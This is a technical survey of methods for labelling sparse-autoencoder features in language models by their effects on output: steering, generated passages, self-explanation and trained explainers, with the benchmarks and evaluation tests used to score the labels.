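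These results don't settle how well token lists describe features. The 0.80 threshold applies to the whole vocabulary, so the Llama feature with 20 stable tokens would fall far below it, with a $C$ of about 0.04. A theme can also stay the same while its tokens change, as with "numbers" in Paulo and colleagues' example. The features came from particular tasks in one layer of one model. Removing a feature is also milder than amplifying it strongly, so a label based on strong steering may make the feature's effect look more consistent than it ordinarily is.

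### Choosing the context and the strength

One response is to describe the effect only in contexts where the feature is active. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with an AI agent called DAFI. By default, DAFI steers at the token where the feature is most active and measures how the logits change. It then writes a label, scores it and revises it for up to ten rounds, and can change the prompt, steering position or strength between rounds.

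A label's score rises when it covers tokens that steering promotes and falls when it covers tokens that steering suppresses. Suppose steering raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The label "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 units of increase and scores 0.83. The label "adjectives" also covers "fierce", so it scores $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. An earlier version of the score counted only promoted tokens, and very broad labels scored well.

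Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with TokenChange on 20 features from each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B:

| Layer | TokenChange | DAFI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 18 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

The comparison favors DAFI, which revises its labels to raise this score and uses the same kind of evidence as the score. TokenChange labels each feature once, from random text. We therefore can't tell from the gap how much of the improvement comes from steering in the right contexts. TokenChange's own scores generally rise toward the output, which suggests that an average over random text is a poor guide to what early features do where they are active, and a better guide for features near the output.

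However, steering a feature in contexts where it is active doesn't guarantee a consistent effect. The features in the geometry study were active in every context, but their effects still varied. A label that DAFI bases on the token with the highest activation may not hold where the feature is only weakly active.

All these methods also change one feature at a time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that steering one feature at one typical strength tests only one of many possible settings, and that other settings can change the feature's label. In their experiments, suppressing any one of three features left unrelated tasks intact, apparently because the other two could substitute for it. When all three were suppressed at the same strength, the model answered those tasks with placeholder text. Random directions that disturbed the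 activations by the same amount did not have this effect in any of the three models tested. A list of token changes for any one of these features would not show their combined effect.

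## Summarizing text generated with the feature amplified

TokenChange and related methods record a feature's effect on the next token. A researcher can also let the steered model keep writing and have an explainer write a label based on what the resulting passages have in common. Most studies instead use such passages to test existing labels.

### The procedure

1. Choose a few openings that suggest no particular topic, such as "I think" and "We".
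2. Let the model continue each opening several times without steering.
3. Generate continuations of the same openings with the feature amplified, at two or more matched strengths.
4. Do the same with a few randomly chosen features.
5. Give the explainer all the passages and ask what the feature's set has more of than the others.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues generate passages in this way to test labels, and their settings are a reasonable starting point. For each feature, they combine three openings with four clamping values, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 passages. They clamp the feature at every token position and generate up to 25 tokens per passage.

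The unsteered set is necessary because a steered passage reflects the opening and the model's habits as well as the feature. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B questions such as what fascinates it, 35 of 36 unsteered answers contained a disclaimer about being an AI. An explainer given only steered answers to these questions could label almost any feature "AI disclaimers".

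The comparison includes random features because a large push in any direction disrupts the text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3 1.7B with 50 random directions, at a strength that distorted the activations as much as strong steering with a feature. The share of distinct words in the answers fell to 65% of its usual level. An explainer comparing only steered and unsteered text might attribute such a drop to the feature. Several random features are better than one, since each may push the text toward its own theme.

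Controls should change the output as much as the feature does, not just add a vector of the same length. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of matched length left the share of distinct words at 90% of normal, while suppressing features cut it to about 30%. If the controls matched only the length, much of the general damage would look specific to the feature.

### Labeling feature 64628

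Feature 64628 is in the residual stream at layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B. It was a dead feature until Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a prompt that activated it, but steering doesn't require such a prompt. These are parts of its six amplified continuations:

| Opening | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | "introduce the game in a way that is not just a tutorial" | "the game is not really balanced" |
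| "The explanation is simple:" | an update to a "new version of the game" | "it is not possible to play" FIFA 22 |
| "We" | "a fun night of bowling" | "a group of players who are looking for new friends" |

All six texts are about playing something, though only three contain the word "game". Tutorials, updates, balance and FIFA 22 suggest video games, but the label "video games" would leave out bowling. A better one is "games and the people who play them, especially video games". The feature's VocabProj label similarly describes gaming, with a focus on players, gameplay and game mechanics.

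Gur-Arieh and colleagues print no unsteered continuations for this feature, but they do print text generated from the same openings with other features. With a feature related to epidemics and crises, "We" led to a public health emergency, so the openings alone don't explain the games, but they may explain the groups of people. Both of this feature's continuations of "We" describe a group, but the model also wrote "We are a team of 1000" when the researchers turned down an unrelated feature about purchasing, so the label should leave groups out.

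### Choosing a strength

Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept their KL targets at 0.25 and 0.5 because text at 1 was less coherent. Their judge matched labels to text about equally well at the higher targets, but this is weaker evidence that an explainer could write a good label from that text. A judge that already has the label "purchasing" can recognize it in a long run of "purchase", whereas an explainer without the label gets only that word, which a token list would have supplied with less computation.

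Matching the strength also may not keep the features' effects comparable throughout the generated text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure the KL divergence on a single next-token prediction, but each steered word becomes part of the context for the words after it. Two features with equally large effects on the first token may have very different effects by the twenty-fifth. This is one reason to use several strengths. A theme that appears in fluent text at low strength and becomes more common at higher strength is better evidence of a feature's effect than one that appears only as the text breaks down.

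Some features are useful only within a very narrow range of steering strengths. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that standard SAE features required precise tuning, because steering had no effect below a "sweet spot" and failed catastrophically above it. Features trained to stay active over a stretch of text affected the meaning at lower strengths and continued to do so at high ones, where standard features often made the model repeat tokens.

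Using the same strength for every feature is risky. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds five times each feature's decoder vector and asks a judge whether the output has moved toward the feature's label. A feature that fails this test may have the wrong label or may just need a different strength.

### How broken text produces empty labels

If an explainer is asked what one set of texts has more of than another, it will nearly always find an answer. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified feature 21165 in Qwen3 1.7B, the model wrote disconnected words from its usual disclaimer, separated by commas: "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". An explainer could confidently label this "AI disclaimers" or "comma-separated lists", but the text mostly shows that the model had stopped working properly.

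Common automatic checks miss this failure. The study's standard check flags text that is very short, repeats a word at least six times in a row or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. The commas triggered none of these rules. Another check measures how hard the text is for the unsteered model to predict, but repetitive text is easy to predict. The broken text from feature 21165 was only 1.3 times as hard to predict as normal text, while text with a real change of style from another feature was 6.8 times as hard. A filter that removes hard-to-predict text could therefore discard the real change of style and keep the broken text.

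The share of distinct words is a better check. One of feature 64628's continuations, "the game has been updated to the new version of the game", has 12 words, nine of them distinct, for a share of 0.75. Longer texts repeat more words, so steered text should be compared with unsteered text of similar length from the same openings. For feature 21165, the share fell from 0.62 to 0.09.

Even after filtering, an explainer may describe the damage from steering instead of the feature. Among cases that passed a stricter version of their check, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took the ten in which steering had changed the vocabulary most. Labelers who did not know which texts were steered described the steered set as looping or repetitive in eight of the ten. "Repetitive text" accurately summarizes those passages but barely helps distinguish one feature from another.

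### What passages can add to a token list

Generated passages can show that a feature changes the language or format of the output. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B with one feature and asked it to introduce itself, and it did so in Portuguese. A reader sees this immediately, whereas the VocabProj prompt includes an instruction to ignore differences between languages. Steered with a feature that an AI agent had chosen for clinical symptoms, the model answered a similar request with a rambling medical history. A list of medical words would show the topic but not the kind of document.

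Steered text can also suggest that a feature affects tone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues label one feature "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". Some of the steered text fits this label, including a migration crisis "of biblical proportions". But the model also wrote about an epidemic of flies in restaurants and an invasion of worms in a barn. The feature may promote an alarmed tone about any problem, large or small, which would be hard to infer from a list containing "epidemic", "crisis" and "invasion".

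Generated passages can also complete a phrase that a feature's list only begins. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that "contact" tops the list but the steered model writes "lenses". Someone who read both would probably think of contact lenses, but the list alone suggests communication.

### The case for token lists

Paulo and colleagues generate steered text to score their labels, but they write the labels from changes in next-token probabilities. They chose these changes to give the explainer a concise and precise prompt. They did not test writing labels from steered text, so their choice is not evidence that doing so produces worse labels.

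Subtle effects are harder to detect in generated passages than in the model's probabilities, because the probabilities can be read directly while each passage is one random sample. Suppose steering raises the share of passages that contain a complaint from 10% to 30%. With 12 passages in each set, the expected number containing a complaint is 1.2 without steering and 3.6 with it. In about 15% of such comparisons, the steered set would contain no more complaints than the unsteered one. A researcher looking for subtle effects therefore needs many more than 12 passages, and the explainer has to read them all.

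Generated passages also mix the feature's effect with the model's ordinary way of continuing a text. Once steering has produced the word "game", the model would probably go on to write about players and updates even without further steering. Next-token changes on a fixed prompt don't have this problem.

People may find the comparison difficult too. In a study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, six graduate students rated labels for 100 features, and VocabProj labels did slightly worse than expected at describing effects. The researchers suggest that people struggle to detect subtle changes across several texts. They cite a separate test in which a language model matched labels to steered text better than three students did. But that test gives the model a margin of 0.15, so passing it supports using the model in place of the students but doesn't show that the model matches labels more accurately.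 Neither experiment directly measured how well people notice subtle changes.

### The steering-grid study

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen come closest to the full procedure. They first labeled feature 26221 in Qwen3 1.7B "AI self-disclaimer", based on the answers that activated it most. They then steered with it while asking the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient. They generated 96 answers at each strength, where the strength is the length of the vector they add:

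| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by the standard check | Distinct words, relative to unsteered | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Amplifying the feature made disclaimers rarer, which should not have happened if the feature simply promoted them. At +500, the model often wrote in a contemplative voice instead, with phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". The standard check detected no problem at this strength, although only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, meaning that they repeated no five-word sequence and had a high enough share of distinct words.

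The researchers then gave steered text to Claude Opus 4.7 and asked for a short description of the concept, without revealing that the text was steered. The 12 passages, all steered at +500, were answers to three questions about the model's interests and three practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Two independent runs produced the same label: "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". When given the four unsteered answers that activated the feature most strongly, Opus 4.7 described introspection about personal thoughts and growth in both runs. It did not mention disclaimers in either run, although two of the four answers began with one.

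In the steered text, the contemplative style could spread to recipes and car engines. But the unsteered answers all came from questions about the model itself, so the labelers never saw how the model normally answers practical requests. The choice of prompts could therefore explain part of the difference between the labels. The researchers tested one feature, included no random-feature set, and did not score the labels. The identical wording shows that the label was repeatable, but not that it was correct.

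Feature 3997 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which also had a label about AI disclaimers, produced a cleaner change of voice. Steering it at a strength of −200 raised the share of answers written mainly as "we" from 5.6% to 100% and lowered the share with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%. Nearly 89% of the answers were intact, and their share of distinct words was 98% of normal. Because the researchers had turned the feature down, a label based on these answers would have to state the direction of steering.

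They also steered with 50 features in Qwen, generating 12,000 texts, and found no further coherent change of this kind. This probably reflects Qwen's behavior at these strengths more than how common such changes are. A push of 500 is about 32% of the typical length of Qwen's residual stream vector, and with feature 26221 it more than halved the share of distinct words. When Llama 3.1 8B was steered with one feature at about 29% of the typical length, that share stayed slightly above normal, and the feature's theme appeared in 50–80% of answers to practical requests. A strength that produces readable evidence in one model can therefore mostly damage the text in another.

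### SAEScientist-Bench

Tan and colleagues tested AI agents on the opposite task, finding a feature for a given concept. The agents search 131,072 features in a layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B by writing texts and measuring activations, and they never see steered text. The benchmark has 20 tasks, with concepts ranging from Portuguese to tax filing, and ten agents attempted each task three times.

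After an agent chooses a feature, the model answers 20 instructions in three ways: without steering, with the feature amplified, and with a random direction of the same length. GPT-4o reads the three answers in shuffled order and rates how strongly each expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. It also rates how well each answer follows the instruction and flags broken text. If $T$ is the average rating for the concept, the steering score is

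$$100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{\text{feature}} - \max(T_{\text{unsteered}},\,T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right)$$

The reference feature for Portuguese raised the rating by 3.4 points over the better control, which gives a score of 85.

Grok 4.6, the best agent on steering, averaged 31.5, while reference features that the researchers had selected in advance averaged 57.8. The best agent scored 92.9 on using activations to separate texts about the concept from other texts, and the reference features scored 98.9. Agents could therefore find features that responded to a concept much more reliably than features that made the model express it.

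The steering score doesn't penalize broken text. For real estate listings, Kimi K3 chose a feature that expressed the concept more strongly than the one two other agents chose, but 52.5% of the answers steered with it were broken, compared with 32.5% with the other feature. The separate ratings show this problem, and a labeling procedure would need a similar check.

The three-way comparison is a useful model for labeling, but the judge's task is easier than an explainer's because the judge is given the concept and a description of what counts as evidence. The benchmark also uses the concept to set the amplification strength for newly chosen features, by checking answers to five trial prompts for relevant words. Someone labeling an unknown feature doesn't know which words to look for, so they have to choose the strength by its effect on the output and the quality of the text.

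### No direct comparison with token-list labels

It is an open question whether steered passages produce better labels than token lists. A literature search found no study that compares scores for the two kinds of label on the same features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues score token-based labels against steered text, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen write labels from steered text without scoring them. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses a different method, in which the steered model names the feature itself.

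A fair comparison would use the same features, explainer and steering strengths for both kinds of label. It would also need new openings for scoring, since otherwise a label written from passages could score well by describing those passages. Even then, a test on steered text might favor labels written from steered text. A test on next-token changes would also be needed to show whether the advantage depended on the kind of evidence used for scoring.

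## Asking the model to describe its own amplified feature

A researcher can amplify a feature while the model answers a question about it, such as "What is the meaning of the word X?", and use the answer as the label. This method, called self-explanation, needs no activating texts, no token list and no second model to explain steered text. However, a language model asked for a meaning will nearly always give one, even if it has nothing to do with the feature.

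### From Patchscopes to SAE features

The method began with activations from ordinary text. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run a model on one prompt, copy the activation vector at one layer and position, and insert it into a run on a second prompt. If the second prompt is "Tell me facts about X" and the copied vector replaces the one at X, the model's continuation can reveal what the vector represents. Vectors from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great" produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

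The logit lens is a special case of this method, in which the copied vector goes straight to the last layer. Inserting the vector earlier leaves the model enough layers to turn it into a sentence. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that those layers can also add information that wasn't in the vector.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, SelfIE, at about the same time. They gave LLaMA 2 70B a message made of five placeholder tokens, replaced the placeholders' activations at layer 3 with the vector to be interpreted, and asked for a summary of the message. In one test, the model had to choose between two possible states of an object in a text-based game. It was right about 60–80% of the time, depending on the layer the vector came from. A classifier trained on 100 examples did about as well.

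In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) replace the copied activation with a feature's decoder direction multiplied by a chosen scale. Their prompt asks for the meaning of the word "X" and supplies the start of the answer, so the model only has to complete a definition. They insert the direction at layer 2, at the position of the X, and report that inserting it at the input works as well. Most of their tests used Gemma 2B.

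### Choosing the strength

The answers depended heavily on the scale. When the scale was too low, the model gave contradictory definitions. When it was too high, the model gave definitions that would fit almost anything, such as a word or phrase that refers to some specific thing. As with ordinary steering, the best scale varied by feature.

Kharlapenko and colleagues used two measures to look for signs that the model had detected the feature. The first, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the residual stream at layer 16, measured at the last token of the prompt. It is low when the signal is too weak, but it keeps rising after the answers have become generic. The second is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word of the answer. Entropy is low when the model is confident. It rises at high scales and often dips between 30 and 50, close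 to the best scale, but its lowest value is usually at a smaller scale, and sometimes at zero, where there is no feature to explain.

Since each measure fails where the other is useful, they normalize both and combine them. For a scale $s$,

$$\text{composite}(s) = \alpha \cdot \text{self-similarity}(s) - (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{entropy}(s)$$

They did not tune the weight $\alpha$ extensively. The composite ranked the best scale among its top three much more often than either measure did alone, so a user would read three candidate labels instead of 32.

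### How often the answers are right

To test the method, the researchers generated 32 answers for each of about half the features in an SAE for layer 6, at scales from 0 to 200, and dropped features with low self-similarity. They used Llama 70B to judge whether the answers agreed with the activation-based labels on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. By this measure, the answers agreed with the labels for about 51% of features when using all 32 answers and 54% when using the top three.

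The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves. They did this twice, once with a more lenient standard, because self-explanation often describes a word's meaning when the feature responds to the word itself. For example, one feature activates most strongly on "compile", and the model's answers described what compiling is. The lenient standard accepted such answers.

| Outcome | Lenient | Strict |
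|---|---|---|
| Both labels correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both correct, but the right self-explanation was outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Only the self-explanation correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the Neuronpedia label correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Feature hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

By the strict standard, self-explanation was right for 59 features and Neuronpedia for 60. The right self-explanation was among the top three answers for only 49 features. The Neuronpedia labels were a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few examples per feature. Because the sample contained only disagreements, these counts don't measure either method's accuracy on features in general.

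Self-explanation does worst on features that concern spelling. For a feature that activates on words beginning with "Char", the model's answers included a gift, apparently from "charity", and something charming, which don't reveal the shared spelling. Asking the model to repeat "X" four times instead of defining it worked better for such features.

Wrong answers are also hard to spot. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on event-handling code. At three different scales, the model defined it as a small hill, a device that detects an event, and a formal meeting. All three definitions are fluent, but only the second is loosely related to the feature. Explanations can be wrong even when self-similarity is high. Kharlapenko and colleagues found a feature that scored well on this measure,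 but neither of their prompts explained it correctly.

### Adding a vision feature to a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, extended the idea to models that accept images. In these models, an image encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, which a language model reads along with the text of the prompt. The researchers trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. To label a feature, they:

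1. Give the encoder a plain white image.
2. Add the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by $\alpha$, at every position in the SAE's layer. (Gemma 3's encoder has 4,096 positions.)
3. Let the rest of the encoder run and pass the result to the language model.
4. Ask the language model to describe, in one sentence, the element that the image highlights.

They chose $\alpha$ using 500 validation features. For comparison, they wrote labels from the five images that activated each feature most. One version hid the parts of the images where the feature was inactive, and the other marked the active parts with a green heatmap. A hybrid method used the same five images and also added the feature to the encoder.

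To score a label, they had an image generator draw pictures from it and measured how strongly the pictures activated the feature. The AUROC is the probability that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so uninformative labels should score about 0.5. They also measured overlap: a segmentation model marked the parts of real images that matched the label, and the researchers compared these with the parts where the feature was active. These are the results for Gemma 3:

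| Method | AUROC, middle layer | AUROC, later layer | Overlap, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.211 |
| Example images, inactive parts hidden | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.211 |
| Example images, heatmap | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.198 |
| Hybrid, inactive parts hidden | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.216 |
| Hybrid, heatmap | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.203 |

Steering alone had the lowest AUROC in both layers, but adding the feature to the example images raised AUROC in every comparison. Both scores measure how well a label predicts what activates the feature, which favors labels written from activating images. The researchers could have tested how well the steering labels predict the feature's effect on output by adding each feature to ordinary photographs and checking whether the model's descriptions changed as expected.

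The steering labels improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. The features stayed the same, so the gain came from the language model's ability to describe them.

The largest model was also the most prone to inventing content. Given the blank image with no feature added, the two smaller models described an empty white space, while the 27-billion-parameter model described a stylized bird in flight. The largest model could therefore confidently label a feature as bird-related even if the feature was too weak to affect its answer.

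Two controls show that the labels depended on which feature the researchers added, so such inventions don't explain the scores. On 1,000 features, the researchers replaced the feature's direction with either a random one of the same length or the direction of another feature. The AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.439 with the random direction and 0.448 with the other feature's. The average activation on pictures drawn from the labels fell from 0.353 to 0.008.

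### Backgrounds mistaken for animals

Labels written from examples can describe something that merely tends to appear alongside the feature. Given one feature's most activating images, the language model wrote "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". When the feature was added to a blank image, where there was no bird to influence the label, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries.

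To measure this bias, Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features for which the steering and example-based labels differed most in overlap score, and had Gemma 3 27B classify each label as background, animal or other. The example-based method labeled background features as animals in 23 cases when the inactive parts of the images were hidden, and in 125 when the images had heatmaps. The difference makes sense because hiding the inactive parts usually hides the animal. The hybrid method made the same mistake in 12 cases with hidden parts and 116 with heatmaps, and steering never made it.

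The researchers selected features on which the two methods' labels differed most, so these counts don't measure how common the mistake is among all 8,192 features. The count of zero for steering may also be true by definition, because the researchers seem to have used the steering label to identify which features represented backgrounds. They did not count the reverse error, in which the steering label describes a background but the feature responds to the animal. The steering labels' high overlap scores support the background interpretation in these cases, but the researchers also used those scores to select the features.

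### Training a model to explain its features

An untrained model has had no practice at describing vectors inserted among its activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a study first released in November 2025, fine-tuned models for the task. They inserted a feature's direction at the input of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a copy of the model to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. On features left out of training, a judge scored the similarity of the new labels to the Neuronpedia ones:

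| Explainer | Similarity (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B, trained | 70.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five scales | 40.1 |

Copying the label of the most similar feature is a good baseline because it shows how well a model could do by memorization alone. The trained model did much better. It reached 71% of its final similarity score with only 1,024 labeled features per layer, or 0.8% of the total.

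The researchers take the gap between Llama and the other models as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. However, Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with similar activations, scored 77.0, so similar activations appear to be enough for a high score. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning changes the explainer, so the model is no longer strictly explaining itself.

Pepper and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the language model unchanged and training only a small adapter, which transforms the direction $h$ before insertion. The simplest version that worked well was

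$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is one number and $b$ is one vector, for a total of 4,097 parameters in Llama 3.1 8B. Training $\alpha$ alone reduced the loss on held-out labels only from 4.83 to 4.54. Adding $b$ reduced it to 1.79, and their best adapter reached 1.62. So about 85% of the improvement came from a vector that is the same for every feature. With a vector of zeros in place of a feature, the adapter produced generic descriptions that resembled the training labels. A low loss therefore shows mainly that the model has learned what labels look like.

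A better test is whether text written to match a label activates the feature. In Llama 3.3 70B, 69.7% of texts written from the best adapter's labels activated the feature, compared with 50.0% for the labels it was trained on. Part of that gap arose because the adapter generated six different labels per feature and only the best was kept. With the original label and five paraphrases, the training labels reached 60.4%. Pepper and colleagues suggest that the adapter can be more accurate than its training labels because it learns from thousands of noisy ones, much as a regression line can be more accurate than the points it was fitted to.

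*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserted each direction at its own layer in Gemma 3 and trained only the layers after it, using 12,000 to 48,000 filtered Neuronpedia labels. With 12,000 labels, the 27-billion-parameter model's descriptions agreed with the reference for 49.2% of features at layer 16 and 20.2% at layer 53. Agreement may drop because the model has fewer layers left to turn a late direction into a sentence. The drop is unfortunate for output-side labeling, because late features tend to have the effects that are easiest to describe.

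All three studies need thousands of existing labels that describe the texts that activate each feature. Training on these labels removes the need to search for activating texts for each new feature, but someone must already have done that search for the training set. It also teaches the model to describe what activates a feature rather than how the feature affects the output.

In principle, a model can be trained to predict effects. In a separate experiment, Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B to predict how its answer would change if they replaced some of its activations with those from another prompt. Its predictions were exactly right 64% of the time, up from 5% before training. A similar model for SAE features would need training labels that describe the results of steering.

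### Input-side or output-side?

Researchers disagree about how to classify self-explanation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues include Kharlapenko and colleagues' method among the earlier approaches they call input-centric and computationally intensive. Ferrando and colleagues call their own method output-centric and causal. Paulo and colleagues don't classify self-explanation in these terms, but they say it could be cheaper than the usual pipeline because the model being studied is also the explainer.

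The untrained method uses no activating texts, so "input-centric" describes it poorly. The model writes the label because someone inserted the feature, so the label is evidence of the feature's effect on the output, though in a very unusual setting. Kharlapenko and colleagues insert directions from layers 6 and 12 at layer 2, in place of a word that the model has to define. Ordinary steering adds the direction at its own layer while the model writes about something else. The label may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of ordinary steering.

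The term "output-centric" fits the vision study better, because the researchers add each feature at its own layer and the model then performs its usual task of describing an image. Trained explainers are closer to input-based methods because, although they generate a label from the feature's direction, they are trained to predict the label that a search for activating texts would have produced.

The difference matters for a feature that activates on business competition and promotes talk of war. An untrained model might define it as "armed conflict", while an explainer trained on Neuronpedia labels should output "business competition". A judge using the Neuronpedia label as the reference would mark "armed conflict" wrong.

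### Telling a description from a guess

The most basic check is to ask the same question without the feature. Chen and colleagues do this for each word of an answer. For word $t_i$, given the prompt and the words before it, their relevancy score is

$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = p(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_{<i},\, \text{inserted vector}) - p(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_{<i})$$

Suppose the answer is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If inserting the vector raises the probability of "Everest" from 1% to 60%, the word scores 0.59. If "tourist" has a probability of 30% with or without the vector, it scores zero. The label should therefore mention Everest and leave out tourism. However, a high score shows only that the vector caused the word, not that the word describes the feature. The feature for event-handling code may well have caused the answer about a small hill.

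Researchers can also check whether the answer depends on the feature by inserting a different direction. The answer should then change, as it did in the vision study's controls. Meng and colleagues found that reversing a direction shifted the meaning of the explanation, which would not happen if the model produced the same plausible labels for any direction. Getting a consistent answer across scales is weaker evidence, because a generic answer can be consistent too.

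An answer can also depend on the inserted vector and still draw its content from the explainer's own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with activations from ordinary text instead of SAE features. They trained one model on facts about invented people and used a second model, not trained on those facts, to read them from the first model's activations. The second model's accuracy was zero for all six kinds of fact. When they reversed the roles, so that only the model reading the activations had been trained on the facts, it gave the "right" answer 12–50% of the time.

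When a model with unchanged weights explains its own feature, the two sets of knowledge are the same, so this mismatch can't arise. The model can still elaborate on a hint, as it apparently did when it went from "Char" to "charity" and then to a gift. The same study also found that a model given only the original text answered questions as accurately as models that read the activations. For an SAE feature, the comparable baseline would be a label written from its VocabProj list, and asking the model adds nothing if that label is just as good.

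The strongest check of a description is whether it predicts something that wasn't used to produce it. Pepper and colleagues test this for inputs. For outputs, a judge could try to match the description to ordinary steered text, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did with other labels, as long as the text's openings don't ask for a definition.

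## The 2025 comparison of input-side and output-side descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared output-side and activation-based labels for the same features, about 12,000 in all, using a common test. They presented the work in July 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They concluded that output-side labels describe a feature's effects better and activation-based labels describe its inputs better. Their scores support the conclusion about inputs for every group of features they tested, but support the conclusion about effects for only some groups.

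### Features and labels

The features came from four models:

| Model | Type of feature | Sampled per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE features, dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 | 40 from each SAE | 4,160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features, dictionary of about 32,000 | 40 from each SAE | 2,560 |
| GPT-2 small | SAE features, dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 | 40 from each SAE | 2,880 |
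| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MLP neurons | 80 | 2,560 |

Each set of SAEs covered both the residual stream and the MLP layers. A residual SAE decomposes the whole running sum at a given depth, while an MLP SAE decomposes only what one MLP layer adds to that sum.

GPT-4o mini wrote the VocabProj and TokenChange labels from each method's list of tokens. For SAE features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the MaxAct labels from Neuronpedia. To check that these labels fairly represented the method, they wrote new MaxAct labels for 1,080 features, each from the five sentences that activated the feature most. The new labels passed the input test 48% of the time and the Neuronpedia labels 46%, a difference within the margin of error.

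For the neurons, the comparison also included a stronger kind of activation-based label, called MaxAct++. The research group Transluce had produced these labels by writing several for each neuron and keeping the one that best helped a model predict the neuron's activations.

### The input test

The input test is the one that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to choose between versions of VocabProj. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five activating sentences and five neutral ones from the label, with instructions to make the activating ones literal and to use the label's own words. A sentence's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. With $x_j^+$ for the activating sentences, $x_j^-$ for the neutral ones and $a_t(x)$ for the feature's activation at token $t$, the label passes if

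$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\max_t a_t(x_j^+) \;>\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\max_t a_t(x_j^-)$$

This test is easy to pass. Suppose an SAE feature reaches an activation of 3 on one of the five activating sentences and stays at zero on the other nine sentences. The activating sentences then average 0.6 and the rest average 0, so the label passes even though four of the five activating sentences did not activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold may oversimplify how features behave.

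The neutral sentences are also easy, because they are about unrelated topics. The label "animals" would probably pass for a feature that responds only to birds. Liu and colleagues, who built the labeling agent DAFI, instead use near misses, which are sentences close to the label's topic that should not activate the feature. They tested labels from SAGE, another agent that writes activation-based labels, on 100 features. About 85% of the sentences that should have activated the feature did, but so did 27% of the near misses, an error the 2025 test can't detect.

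The 2025 input test also cannot detect a label that covers only part of what a feature responds to, because the test sentences all come from the label. If a feature responds to both birds and airports, the label "birds" still passes. *FADE* (2025), a framework that scores labels on several measures, similarly criticizes the test for missing some failures that the framework's own measures catch.

Input scores are also hard to compare between SAE features and neurons. An SAE feature is off on most text, so a useless label usually produces zero activation on both sides, and a tie counts as a failure. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so ties are rare and a useless label should pass about half the time. This probably explains much of why the neurons' labels have far higher input scores.

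### The output test

The output test checks whether a label describes what the feature does to generated text. It uses the 12 steered passages described earlier, six generated with the feature turned up and six with it turned down, plus 12 from each of two randomly chosen features. A judge reads the label and the three sets, then tries to pick the set that came from the labeled feature. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

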